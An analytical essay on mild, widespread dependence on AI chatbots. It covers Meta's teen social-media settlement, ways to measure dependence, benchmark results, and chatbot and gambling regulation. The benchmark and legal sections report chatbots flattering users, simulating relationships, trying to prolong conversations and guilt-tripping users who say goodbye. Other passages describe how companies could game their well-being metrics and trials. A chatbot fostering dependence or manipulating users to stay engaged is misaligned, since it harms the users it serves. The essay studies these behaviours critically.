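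Gioino contrasts the clause with the 1998 settlement between American states and tobacco companies, which reduced the companies' payments if they lost market share to firms that hadn't signed. The two arrangements are more alike than this contrast suggests, because in both a company pays less when rivals stay out. However, the tobacco companies had to lose customers before their payments fell, while Meta keeps the $5 billion if its rivals refuse, even if no teenagers leave Instagram.

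The clause is also ambiguous evidence of Meta's interests. If its rivals join, Meta must pay another $502 million a year and accept tighter limits. It may consider this worthwhile to bind its competitors. It may also expect at least one of them to refuse, which would give Meta a larger headline figure and some favourable publicity at no cost.

The argument that people use several apps had already helped Meta in court. Jess Nall, a lawyer who defends technology companies, told Gioino that Meta had long argued that nobody could prove it had harmed users who were on multiple platforms. Meta's claim that teenagers switch apps may be true, but the company had good reasons to make it even if it was false.

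### What the rivals have done

TikTok has accepted similar limits in one state, Alabama. In a settlement on September 25, it agreed to a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6am and prompts after 15, 60 and 90 minutes, according to CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*. Keller considers TikTok's commitments weak compared with Meta's, though some of the wording is identical.

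This doesn't trigger the clause in Meta's settlement, which requires a one-hour limit and the participation of Snap and YouTube. Neither company appears to have made a comparable deal with any state. YouTube settled a 15-year-old's lawsuit in June (Mion, 2026, *Google's YouTube reaches settlement in lawsuit alleging child social media addiction*). Snap settled with two plaintiffs in early November, during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Paying an individual plaintiff ends one case but doesn't require a company to change its app for anyone else.

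TikTok's deal also includes a conditional payment. Alabama receives $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* (Jones, 2026) puts the number required at 40. Alabama therefore has a financial reason to recommend TikTok's terms to other states, even if those states could get stricter ones.

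Weak terms for TikTok could also weaken the limits on Meta. If a state that signed Meta's settlement later gives a rival an easier deal on time limits, age checks or auditing, it must offer Meta terms at least as favourable. Alabama signed Meta's settlement, so it may have to relax some of Meta's obligations there. The same clause could discourage other states from being lenient with TikTok, because they might then have to make concessions to Meta.

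### How good the settlement is

The most common criticism is that Meta has limited teenagers' time without changing why they find it hard to stop. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, noted that the settlement leaves infinite scroll in place (Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). A feed with infinite scroll has no natural end. Personalised recommendations also stay on by default unless a teenager or parent chooses the alternative. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, observe that the deal leaves Meta's core recommendation business largely intact.

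This omission matters most to teenagers who use the apps for less than two hours a day but still more than they would like. They will see the prompts and get fewer notifications, but the app will otherwise be much the same. The daily limit mainly affects heavy users, but it is easy to verify, whereas a court would struggle to decide whether a feed had become less compelling.

Meetali Jain, the executive director of Tech Justice Law, says the settlement relies too much on parents. A parent who is tired of arguing can turn the limit off. But people often leave defaults in place, and the settlement requires Meta to ask how long any change should last, with options as short as one day. A default limit is stronger than an optional reminder, which leaves the decision to the person who has trouble stopping.

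Other critics worry about how the public will know whether the changes work. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit organisation, said that the states would apparently have to keep the full audit reports confidential. The published summaries only partly address this, because outside researchers won't be able to check the underlying data. Meta could also comply with every term without making teenagers any better off. Arturo Béjar, who used to work on child safety at Meta and testified at the trial, wanted the company to have to achieve results, not just introduce features.

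Some lawyers think the deal could entrench Meta. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, called it a "Trojan horse" for industry self-regulation and feared that it would keep out new platforms with healthier designs. A new platform joins the rivals that must accept the limits once it has at least 5 million American teenage users a month and they average at least 30 minutes a day. Lawrence's concern is plausible for fast-growing platforms, but this threshold would exempt most small ones.

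Keller objects on free speech and democratic grounds. She argues that settlements let states obtain restrictions that the First Amendment would stop them from passing as laws, while users, including children, have no real chance to challenge them. AEI, a conservative think tank, lists the related criticism that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation". These arguments are a reason to prefer a public law, if a legislature could pass one that survived in court, but they don't show that a two-hour limit is a bad idea.

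Meta denies the states' allegations and admits no wrongdoing. It presents the settlement as a new industry standard that builds on its earlier protections for teenagers, and it wants laws requiring app stores to verify users' ages. But Meta could have announced a daily limit voluntarily during more than two years of negotiations, and it accepted this one during a trial. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, told Fortune (2026) that the deal was weaker than his state's. New Mexico's time limit is looser, however, at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

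### How chatbots differ

The settlement shows that legal pressure can make a company limit ordinary overuse, at least by teenagers. It came nearly five years after the leak of Facebook's research and almost three years after the states sued. Chatbot companies may face similar pressure sooner. All nine states that sued OpenAI in October and November 2026 had signed Meta's settlement in August, so their attorneys general already knew what such a case could achieve. Character.AI also moved faster than Meta, ending open-ended chat for minors about a year after the first family sued it.

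Copying Meta's terms would do little for Owen, even if he were 17, because his conversations are too short for a two-hour limit or a 15-minute prompt to affect them. The terms on hiding likes and offering a different feed don't apply to a chatbot, which has neither. Having the chatbot ask for his own view before it answers might be a closer equivalent, but a regulator would find this much harder to define and audit than a time limit.

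A time limit reduces Meta's ad revenue from teenagers, but it saves money for a chatbot company that charges a flat fee, because heavy users stop for the night. Such a company might therefore accept a time limit readily while resisting changes that make people less likely to renew their subscriptions. The states could then win a concession that sounds as tough as Meta's but reduces dependence much less.

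The competition argument is stronger for chatbots in one respect, because people can switch to another chatbot without leaving friends behind. That supports OpenAI's call for industry-wide policies. As with social media, the test is whether the company would support a specific rule that reduced its own profits if its competitors had to follow it too.

Meta's settlement could increase chatbot use because it excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots from the future rivals that must accept the limits. A teenager who has used up two hours on Instagram can spend the rest of the evening talking to a companion app, and neither Meta's limit nor any later extension of it to new platforms will apply.

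The states suing OpenAI also lack a kind of evidence they had against Meta. Facebook had asked ordinary users whether they could control their use, and Haugen made the answers public. No similar survey by a chatbot company has been published or leaked.

Even with that evidence, the states obtained limits only for minors. Facebook's surveys covered users of all ages, and most of the 360 million people in the resulting estimate were presumably adults. Meta's settlement sets no time limits, night blocks or prompts for adults, unless Meta mistakes them for teenagers.

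## How to measure harm that is mild and widespread

Chatbot companies mostly publish scores for their models' answers rather than surveys like Facebook's, and those scores can't show how many people are like Owen.

### Why tests of single replies miss dependence

Suppose two people ask a chatbot what to cook tonight, and it gives both the same sensible recipe. One is asking for the first time, while the other has asked every evening since March. Anyone grading the two replies has to give them the same mark, however strict the grading, because the replies don't show what the second person did on other evenings or whether he could still choose a meal by himself.

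Tests of single replies suit Ruth's case much better, because her message reveals the danger and one bad answer could do terrible harm. Vecchione and colleagues argue that existing safety frameworks focus on moments like hers and largely miss reliance that deepens over weeks. One person they interviewed noticed this kind of gradual change only after wondering why a conversation with a chatbot had been so upsetting.

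Even several weeks may be too short. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* followed up a 2024 experiment in which some participants used a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day. After five weeks, they reported no measurable increase in dependency. A year later, the researchers surveyed 114 of the original participants. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI at the end of the experiment now reported more problematic use. Whether they used it to manage their feelings explained more of this link than how often they used it. (The researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so they can't say how much it had grown.)

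A high pass rate is also weak evidence of how a chatbot affects users' lives. OpenAI's model followed the company's rules on emotional reliance in 97% of test answers. If the same rate applied in ordinary use and failures were independent, someone who had 100 such exchanges would have a 95% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Counting bad answers would still be a poor measure of harm, because a bad answer might do none and 100 acceptable ones might still lead the person to see less of their friends.

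### Asking users

Five other measures look at users instead of replies.

| Measure | Data collected | Figure computed |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to use the chatbot less | Survey answers from a random sample of users | Share who would rather use it less |
| Dependence scale | Each person's score on a questionnaire | Full distribution of scores |
| Randomised break or feature removal | Later well-being of people with and without the chatbot or feature | Difference between the groups' averages |
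| Human contact and unaided skill | Time spent with people, and results on tasks done without AI, at the start and end | Average change, compared with a control group |
| Heaviest users | Messages or payments per account | Share from the top 1%, or a measure of inequality |

The share of users who would rather use the chatbot less is the measure closest to the definition of mild dependence, and it is easy to collect. That share could be large. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 74 of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. One participant felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision, which is almost exactly Owen's problem. But the researchers recruited only people who used chatbots at least once a week, through an online panel and a newsletter for interns, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of young adults are dependent.

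This kind of survey would show how many people are uneasy about their use, but not how much that use harms them. It would also miss anyone who hasn't noticed a problem. People can say what they wish for, but they are poor at recalling what they did. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 514 customers of a betting site, of whom only 4.1% could report their results for the previous 30 days to within 10% of the true figure. A company should therefore ask users about their wishes but measure their use from its own records.

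A company could lower the share of users who say they want to cut down by surveying people just after a helpful answer, or by growing. Suppose 10 million of its 100 million users want to cut down. It then attracts another 100 million casual users, of whom 2 million want to cut down. The share falls from 10% to 6%, even though 2 million more people want to cut down. To keep growth from hiding this increase, the company could publish the number as well as the share, with separate results for people who joined more than a year ago.

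A dependence scale can show how strongly each person is affected, but reporting only the share above a cut-off discards most of that information. Suppose a scale runs from 1 to 5 with a cut-off of 4, and 2% of users score above the cut-off while the rest average 1.5. If an update raises everyone else's score by 0.3 without pushing anyone past 4, the company will still report 2%, although 98% of its users have become more dependent. The company could also lower the reported share by moving a few people from 4.1 to 3.9. Publishing the full distribution would reveal both changes.

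Gambling research also suggests that it is worth asking about mild problems. Browne and colleagues describe a survey of Indigenous Australians in which 44.7% of problem gamblers reported household arguments over gambling, compared with 0.9% of non-problem gamblers. The figures for separation or divorce were 21.5% and 0.3%. Asking about arguments, the less serious harm, identified about twice as many problem gamblers as asking about separation or divorce.

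Existing chatbot scales aren't ready to measure mild, widespread dependence. As noted earlier, they match poorly with young adults' own accounts of their dependence. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) warns that people who use AI heavily to save time and people who use it to cope with loneliness may get similar scores. A better scale would separate these groups. It could also adapt the format of a gambling questionnaire that asks how serious a problem is and then how much gambling caused it. Outsiders should choose the questions, because a company could get low scores by picking statements few people would agree with.

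### Taking something away

Unlike a survey, a randomised trial can show what effects the chatbot caused. The company could randomly assign some users to stop using the chatbot, but that would remove its benefits along with its harms. The company would learn more about what to change by removing a single feature, such as the chatbot's memory of past conversations.

There have been few such trials. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, note that little research estimates the causal effect of chatbot use on mental health and flourishing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on mental health as limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies.

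The two-week break that Zhao and colleagues tested also shows why researchers need usage records. Two weeks after the break ended, people who had taken it reported much less time on AI than the control group did (a difference of 0.43 standard deviations). But among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly.

The easiest way to game a trial is to make it too small or too short to detect harm, then report that it found none. A company could also run many trials and publish only the most flattering. If it tested 20 features that had no effect on well-being, it should expect about one statistically significant result by chance at the usual 5% level. Publishing the plan for every trial in advance, including the smallest effect the trial could detect, would make both tricks obvious.

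### Human contact and unaided skill

Owen may not notice that he sees his sister less often or has become worse at making decisions. To measure these changes, researchers could ask him how much time he spent with other people in the past week, and have him plan some meals or answer an invitation without AI. They would repeat this months later and compare his results with those of a control group.

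A study needs a starting measurement to show whether users have changed. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, but its analysis used a measure of their contact with people taken only at the second survey. It can't show whether that contact had fallen.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* cites a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues, who found that immediate improvements in performance with AI could conceal a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment. But losing a skill isn't always harmful. A programmer who has Claude write code may not mind getting worse at writing it. Researchers should ask people at the start of a study which skills they want to keep, and count only the loss of those skills as harm.

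A company could game a test of users' skills by training its chatbot to coach them on the tested tasks. It could game a measure of users' contact with other people by counting messages that the chatbot wrote for them. Researchers should therefore vary the tasks and measure time spent with people instead of counting messages.

### The heaviest users

A company already knows how many messages each account sends and how much it pays, so it could report, at almost no cost, what share of each comes from its heaviest users. Fiedler and colleagues proposed something similar for gambling, with operators reporting a Gini coefficient to regulators. It measures how unequally customers' spending is distributed, from 0 if they all spend the same to nearly 1 if one customer accounts for everything. Forrest and McHale report that Fiedler and colleagues found values above 0.8 for gambling in France, Germany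 and Québec, compared with what they said was a norm of 0.6 for ordinary goods.

Fiedler and colleagues suggested that regulators impose tougher controls where the coefficient was higher. Where it is higher, more of the spending comes from heavy gamblers, who are often being harmed, and controls would place little burden on light gamblers.

Forrest and McHale object that the coefficient ignores how much people spend. It is zero whether 1,000 customers each spend £2 a week or £200 a week, although many may be unable to afford £200. Very different patterns can also produce the same value. Suppose half of one chatbot's users send all of its messages in equal numbers, while 1% of another's users send 51% of its messages and the other 99% send equal numbers. The coefficient is 0.5 for both.

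The measure is almost useless for chatbot revenue because most users pay nothing. Even if all of ChatGPT's subscribers paid the same price, the February 2026 figures would give a coefficient of about 0.94, higher than for many gambling products.

Counting messages is better but can still be misleading. Suppose the top 1% of users send 30% of all messages. If everyone else becomes more dependent and sends twice as many, the top 1%'s share falls to about 18%. A company scored on that share could therefore improve its score by making ordinary users more dependent.

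People can use chatbots heavily without depending on them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the full paper on Anthropic's disempowerment research, instructs an automated classifier not to treat length alone as evidence of dependency, even in conversations of more than 100 messages. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, the dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but session length did not clearly separate them. How often someone turns to a chatbot may be a better warning sign than how many messages they send, though a programmer who isn't dependent would also score highly on this measure.

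### Tests of model behaviour

Trials take months, but a company can test a model's behaviour in hours, before anyone uses it. Several research groups have built tests for behaviour that might encourage dependence.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) used 368 prompts to test how models respond to people seeking companionship. It classified each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Reinforcement was much more common in all four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4). Those models are now old, but *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used the same test with three AI judges instead of one, and the three judges each gave a different label in only about 1.6% of cases.

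HumaneBench tests whether replies put users' well-being first, including when a model is told to disregard that principle. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues adapted criteria from it and 25 other tests for ImpactBench. In their October 2026 results, models showed the desirable behaviours related to users' agency and purpose 56.0% of the time and avoided the undesirable ones 43.9% of the time. Models also showed more dependence-building behaviour with simulated teenagers than with adults.

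In an ImpactBench example similar to Owen's case, a learner asks the chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course, and keeps pressing for an answer. To pass, the chatbot has to invite the learner to weigh the options against their own interests. But the conversations last at most six turns, and the simulated users try to make the chatbot fail, so the scores don't measure how often it would fail with real users.

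In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages. These came from messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT, and about two-thirds were rewritten. The researchers checked the replies for nine kinds of behaviour, including flattery, posing as a substitute for human relationships, and trying to prolong the conversation.

| Model | Released | Checks failed |
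|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 67.3% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% |

This is rapid progress that doesn't seem to come from training on the published questions. The researchers kept a second set of 229 longer conversations secret, and Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra also had the lowest failure rates on those, at 20.1% and 24.0%. The scores don't describe typical conversations, though, because the researchers selected messages that earlier models had failed on. They also looked mainly for casual chat, which leaves out many of Owen's practical questions, and excluded requirements about long-term use.

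No one appears to have checked any of these four tests against outcomes in people. The published checks mostly concern the grading. For example, a majority of experts agreed with ImpactBench's automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Huang and colleagues say that a failure indicates behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not a demonstrated harm.

The evidence is strongest for sycophancy. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral one did. This is a reason to test for sycophancy, but it doesn't show that people are better off using a model with a 14% failure rate than one with a 29% failure rate.

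To test whether a model's score predicts what happens to its users, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different models and compare the scores with the users' outcomes. They would need many models, because with only five, the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, and with ten, 0.63.

Until someone does this, the tests are most useful for spotting changes. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising language models for well-being, recommends rerunning the same scenarios after every update. It also proposes contacting willing users days or weeks after a conversation. These follow-ups could eventually show which scores matter.

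### A worked trial

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot should do less of its users' thinking for them. In a new version, the chatbot asks for the user's view before recommending a meal or a reply to an invitation, though the user can skip the question. Researchers recruit adults who use the chatbot most days and would rather rely on it less. They exclude anyone in crisis, then randomly assign half the participants to use the new version for a year.

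A trial of a change to a chatbot can be much smaller if it recruits dependent users. If the change helped only those users, and they made up one in ten of all users, the average effect in a random sample would be a tenth as large, and the trial would need 100 times as many people to detect it.

The main outcome is general well-being after 12 months, measured with a questionnaire whose scores researchers can convert to a scale from 0 to 1. Participants also complete it at the start and after three and six months. The researchers separately record how much time participants spend with other people, how well they make decisions unaided, whether they want to use the chatbot less, and whether they renew their subscriptions.

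The smallest effect worth detecting should depend on what would change the company's decision. One reasonable choice is the earlier break-even point of 0.0045 of a year's well-being, or 0.03 of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − *ρ*²) / *d*²

people at the end, where *ρ* is the correlation between a person's well-being at the start and at the end. The table assumes a correlation of 0.7 and that 30% of participants drop out. That may be optimistic, since *Living with AI Companions* lost 63% in a year.

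| Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) | Equivalent loss of well-being per year | Total participants to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 16 days | 250 |
| 0.10 | 5.5 days | 2,300 |
| 0.03 | 1.6 days | 25,400 |
| 0.015 | 20 hours | 101,700 |

Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.30, the size used in the first row, but much smaller effects are realistic. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of the wellness app Flourish, found improvements in students' loneliness and sense of belonging with standardised coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04.

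If a trial with 25,400 participants found no difference in average well-being between the two groups, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.02, so the researchers could rule out an effect of 0.03. They still couldn't conclude that mild dependence was harmless, because the new version might remove only part of that dependence. If it removed half, they would need the larger trial in the last row to detect the same underlying harm.

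Some participants would also take their questions to another chatbot. The researchers should still count them in their original group, because the people who switch may differ from those who stay. If a fifth of the new-version group switched and got no benefit, the average effect would fall from 0.03 to 0.024, and the trial would need about 39,700 people.

A trial of 25,400 people would be large for a university but small for a company with a billion users. Zhao and colleagues paid each participant $22.25 for completing all the surveys. At that rate, the trial would cost about $565,000, not including staff or the cost of finding enough dependent users.

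The same trial would show whether helping Owen costs the company money. If monthly renewals fell from 92% to 90%, 28% of subscribers would remain after 12 renewals instead of 37%. The researchers could detect that difference with about 460 subscribers in each group, roughly a twentieth of the number they need to detect the effect on well-being. A company that runs ordinary-sized tests will therefore discover that a change loses customers long before it discovers any benefit to their well-being.

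### Who should run it and what to publish

Only the company can change the chatbot and count renewals, so it has to take part in the trial. But it shouldn't choose the outcome measure or analyse the results alone, because it would profit from finding no harm. Independent researchers could publish the plan, collect the survey answers and analyse the results, while the company paid for the work and supplied usage records. Meta's settlement already gives an outside auditor access to internal data, although auditors who check compliance don't necessarily know how to run a trial.

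Forrest and McHale obtained records from seven gambling operators on the condition that they never analyse any operator separately. They could show how much the industry depended on heavy gamblers, but not which company depended on them most. A similar condition on chatbot data would prevent researchers from showing which companies had the worst results.

The researchers could work with survey answers, subscription renewals, and the number of messages and days of use, without reading anyone's conversations. They could store names separately. Many people would probably agree to this. In Zhao and colleagues' follow-up survey, 326 of 442 participants chose to share their ChatGPT usage data. But answers about loneliness and well-being are sensitive even without names, so participants should give explicit consent, and nobody should publish results for groups so small that a person could be identified.

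The overall results should be public, whatever they show. Researchers should report each outcome separately, because a combined score could hide a loss of friendships behind a gain in productivity. Ruan and colleagues similarly argue that measures of flourishing shouldn't let gains in one area conceal serious losses in another.

Besides the legal risk discussed earlier, companies have another understandable reason to object to publishing the results. If only one company ran the trial and found that its chatbot made people slightly worse off, that chatbot would look more harmful than competing ones that had never been tested.

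## Rules that would reach most users

A law can bind every chatbot company at once, so no company has to worry about losing customers to a less careful competitor. Several governments passed chatbot laws in 2025 and 2026, but most of the provisions protect minors or people in crisis. These laws would change almost nothing about how a chatbot treats an adult who asks practical questions.

### Chatbot laws in December 2026

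The dates in the table show when each law's main duties take effect.

| Law | People in crisis | Minors | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law (2025) | Referral to a crisis line | – | Reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human |
| California, SB 243 (January 2026) | Referral and a published protocol | Break reminder every three hours; limits on sexual content | Notice that the chatbot isn't human, if users might think it was |
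| China, Interim Measures (July 2026) | Intervention and a call to an emergency contact | No virtual partners or relatives; a special mode with time limits | Ban on fostering dependence; reminder every two hours; easy exit |
| Oregon, SB 1546 (January 2027) | Referral, then "additional intervention" | Break reminder every three hours; limits on rewards for use | Notice that the chatbot isn't human, if users might think it was |
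| Washington, HB 2225 (January 2027) | Referral, including for eating disorders | Hourly reminder; ban on many ways of prolonging use | Reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human |
| New York, second law (January 2027) | – | Ban on flattery, simulated relationships and content promoting self-harm | Age check before a company offers the banned features |
| California, SB 1119 (July 2027) | Alerts to parents of minors at risk | Time limits, risk assessments and audits | – |

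The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs", except those used only for practical purposes such as customer service. *The Rest of the West*, an analysis by the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, warns that this definition could include general-purpose chatbots. But the law gives adults who are not in crisis little beyond a notice that they are talking to a machine.

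The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an official analysis of the bill as it stood in July 2025, lists a duty to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". That duty could have helped Owen, because it applied to adults and concerned ordinary use, but the final law left it out. The industry objections in the analysis concern the definition of a companion chatbot, the burden of notices and audits, and lawsuits over trivial violations. None of them is about the engagement rule, so they don't show that lobbying removed it.

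California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots in 2025 because it might have amounted to a ban (DLA Piper, 2025). In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. The law limits minors' time with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher, 2026). It also requires independent child safety audits (California Legislature, 2026). OpenAI supported the law, but this doesn't show that the company would accept similar limits for adults.

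New York's second law, signed on October 28, regulates the chatbot's behaviour most closely. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors, including flattery, claims to have human emotions and statements implying a personal relationship. Companies must confirm that a user is an adult before offering any of them. Owen could therefore refuse to prove his age and get a chatbot that doesn't flatter him, if the company still let him use it.

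By June 2026, 11 states had chatbot laws (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes crisis protocols as a universal requirement and lists seven states that require regular reminders for adults. But these reminders tell people they are talking to an AI, which Owen already knows.

FPF also names the federal SAFE Bots Act, GUARD Act and CHAT Act. The GUARD Act, as introduced in 2025, would have barred minors from AI companions. Congress was still doing little to regulate AI in late October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), and President Trump had warned states against regulating it.

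China's rules do more for adults. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The Interim Measures forbid companies from pandering to users in ways that foster emotional dependence and damage their real relationships. Companies also may not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI policy, which had previously focused on controlling content.

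News and legal summaries have made these rules sound both stricter and narrower than they are. Xinhua (2026) reported that platforms must limit excessive use, but the rules do not cap how long adults can use a service. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links the two-hour reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but the rules require it for anyone who uses a service continuously for two hours.

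The Chinese rules would probably not cover Owen's questions about dinner, since they exclude question answering and work assistants that involve no continuing emotional interaction. The fines are also small. The fine for a serious violation is usually at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if the violation harms someone's life or health. MiniMax's companion app earned $15,000 worldwide about every five hours in 2025. But regulators can order a company to stop offering a service, which is a much bigger threat than a fine.

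Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban protects adults and, according to the act's preamble, covers harms that accumulate over time. But it does not cover giving Owen sensible advice about an invitation, because that is not manipulation. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay, breached a separate law, the Digital Services Act. That law was written for online platforms and search engines, so it fits social media better than chatbots.

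### Limits on use and spending

A government could cap how much people use a product or spend on it. Several European countries do this for online gambling, or were planning to when Forrest and McHale described their rules in 2024.

| Country | Limit or check |
|---|---|
| Finland | Losses of €2,000 a month on online slots |
| Germany | Deposits of €1,000 a month for online sports betting, across all licensed operators |
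| Belgium | Deposits of €200 a week on each website, with exemptions on request |
| Netherlands | Affordability check above €700 a month in deposits, which may not exceed 30% of income |
| Britain (proposed) | Affordability check after losing £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days |

These limits mostly affect heavy gamblers. Their strength depends on whether they apply to each company separately or to all companies combined. Belgium's limit applies to each website, so someone who uses five can deposit €1,000 a week. Germany's limit is €1,000 a month across all licensed betting sites. A time limit on each chatbot would have the same weakness as Belgium's limit, because someone who reached it could open another chatbot within seconds.

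Customers can also leave the regulated market. Forrest and McHale warn that heavy gamblers may move to unlicensed foreign sites if limits or checks become too strict. Studies of people banned from casinos provide some direct evidence of similar behaviour. Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024), in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, review a study in which many of those banned kept gambling in neighbouring jurisdictions. In another study, about a third of people who had asked several venues to exclude them gambled at one of those venues anyway. Chatbot users have even easier alternatives, including free models they can download and run on their own computers.

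A spending limit would have little effect on a $20 subscription, so a limit on chatbots would probably restrict time. But time spent is a poor measure of dependence. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are mildly dependent, and that 5% of dependent users and 5% of the rest use it for more than two hours a day. A two-hour cap would restrict 5 million people, only 500,000 of them dependent. The other 9.5 million dependent users, including Owen, would not be restricted.

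Exempting work from time limits would spare many programmers, but they often use the same app as Owen. The company would have to read users' conversations to decide what counted as work, and someone who wanted more time could ask for help with a spreadsheet. Time limits make more sense for companion apps, which people seldom use for work and where conversations can last for hours.

### Reminders and voluntary limits

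Reminders and optional limits cost users very little because anyone can ignore them. Unfortunately, most people do.

Riley and colleagues describe a study of almost 50,000 gamblers in which only 1.31% chose to set a deposit limit. Heavy gamblers who set one cut their spending more than those who didn't, but they may already have been trying to cut down. In an experiment by Heirene and Gainsbury, messages to around 25,000 customers of Australian betting sites raised the share who set a limit, but only from 0.08% to 0.71%. Ivanova and colleagues also persuaded more gamblers to set limits, but found that this did not reduce their gambling.

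The evidence on messages during play is mixed too. In one study, pop-ups were linked to better adherence to limits gamblers had set themselves, except among those who gambled mainly to make money. In another, personalised feedback did not help people keep to their limits on a virtual gambling machine.

If a message to 100 million chatbot users had the same effect as the one in Australia, another 630,000 people would set a limit. Even if all of them were among the 10 million mildly dependent users, they would make up only about 6% of that group. Riley and colleagues report that people avoid limit-setting tools partly because they see them as meant for gamblers who already have a problem. Owen, who feels fine apart from some unease about decisions, would probably see a similar tool for chatbots as meant for addicts.

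Uptake can be far higher when someone presents the choice well. In the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues, researchers guided participants through setting limits, and 78% used the limits they had set. A law could require chatbot companies to ask every new user to choose a limit, with "no limit" as one of the answers. Companies could still evade the purpose of the rule by making "no limit" the largest button.

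A better reminder for Owen would count how often he asks for help with decisions, not how long he spends with the chatbot. Once a week, the chatbot could show him the number and offer to ask for his own view first in future. The programmer would see the offer too, but dismissing it would take only a few seconds.

Suppose the reminder takes each of 100 million users five seconds a week. That is about 820 years of their time annually. In the earlier break-even example, a user base of this size lost 45,000 years of well-being a year to mild dependence. Even if each second spent on the reminder counted as a full second of lost well-being, the reminder would be worthwhile if it reduced mild harm by more than about 2%. The reduction might be smaller than that, but a company could test this cheaply.

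### Bans on particular designs

In 2006 Norway banned note acceptors, the slots that take banknotes on gambling machines. People could still gamble as much as they liked, but they had to use coins. Hansen and Rossow found that teenagers' gambling then fell at low, intermediate and high frequencies. Problem gambling among them also became less common, according to *Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023). Other changes in Norway at the time could have contributed, but this is still some of the best evidence that a small inconvenience for everyone can reduce both ordinary and excessive use.

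The result fits what Kesaite and colleagues call the total consumption model, in which harm in a population rises and falls with average consumption. Whether a government should restrict everyone or only heavy users depends on how steeply harm rises with use. Suppose 95 people use a product for one hour a week and five use it for ten.

| How harm rises with use | Heavy users' share of the harm | Fall in total harm if everyone uses the product 10% less |
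|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 34% | 10% |
| With the square of use | 84% | 19% |

If harm is proportional to use, a rule for the five heavy users misses about two-thirds of the harm. If harm rises with the square of use, the rule can reach most of it, though a small reduction by everyone also works well. Kesaite and colleagues found seven gambling studies that tried to measure this relationship. Five mostly found that harm rose steeply among the heaviest gamblers, but several of these had sorted people into unequal categories and treated the categories as equal steps, which can make harm appear to rise steeply when it doesn't. The two that avoided this problem found that risk rose roughly in proportion to gambling or levelled off. No comparable curve exists for chatbots, and hours of use would be the wrong measure for Owen anyway.

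Requiring a chatbot to ask for Owen's view before giving its own might be the nearest equivalent of making gamblers use coins. He could still get an answer, with slightly more effort. None of the laws in the table requires this. The question would irritate people who just want a recipe, so a sensible rule would let users turn it off, and Owen might do so on the first evening.

Some designs are easier to ban because they benefit almost no users. China requires companies to let users leave promptly and forbids them to obstruct an exit by continuing the conversation. These rules would outlaw the guilt-inducing replies to farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in five of the six companion apps they tested. A company could still get around them by having a character hint at a secret before the user tries to leave.

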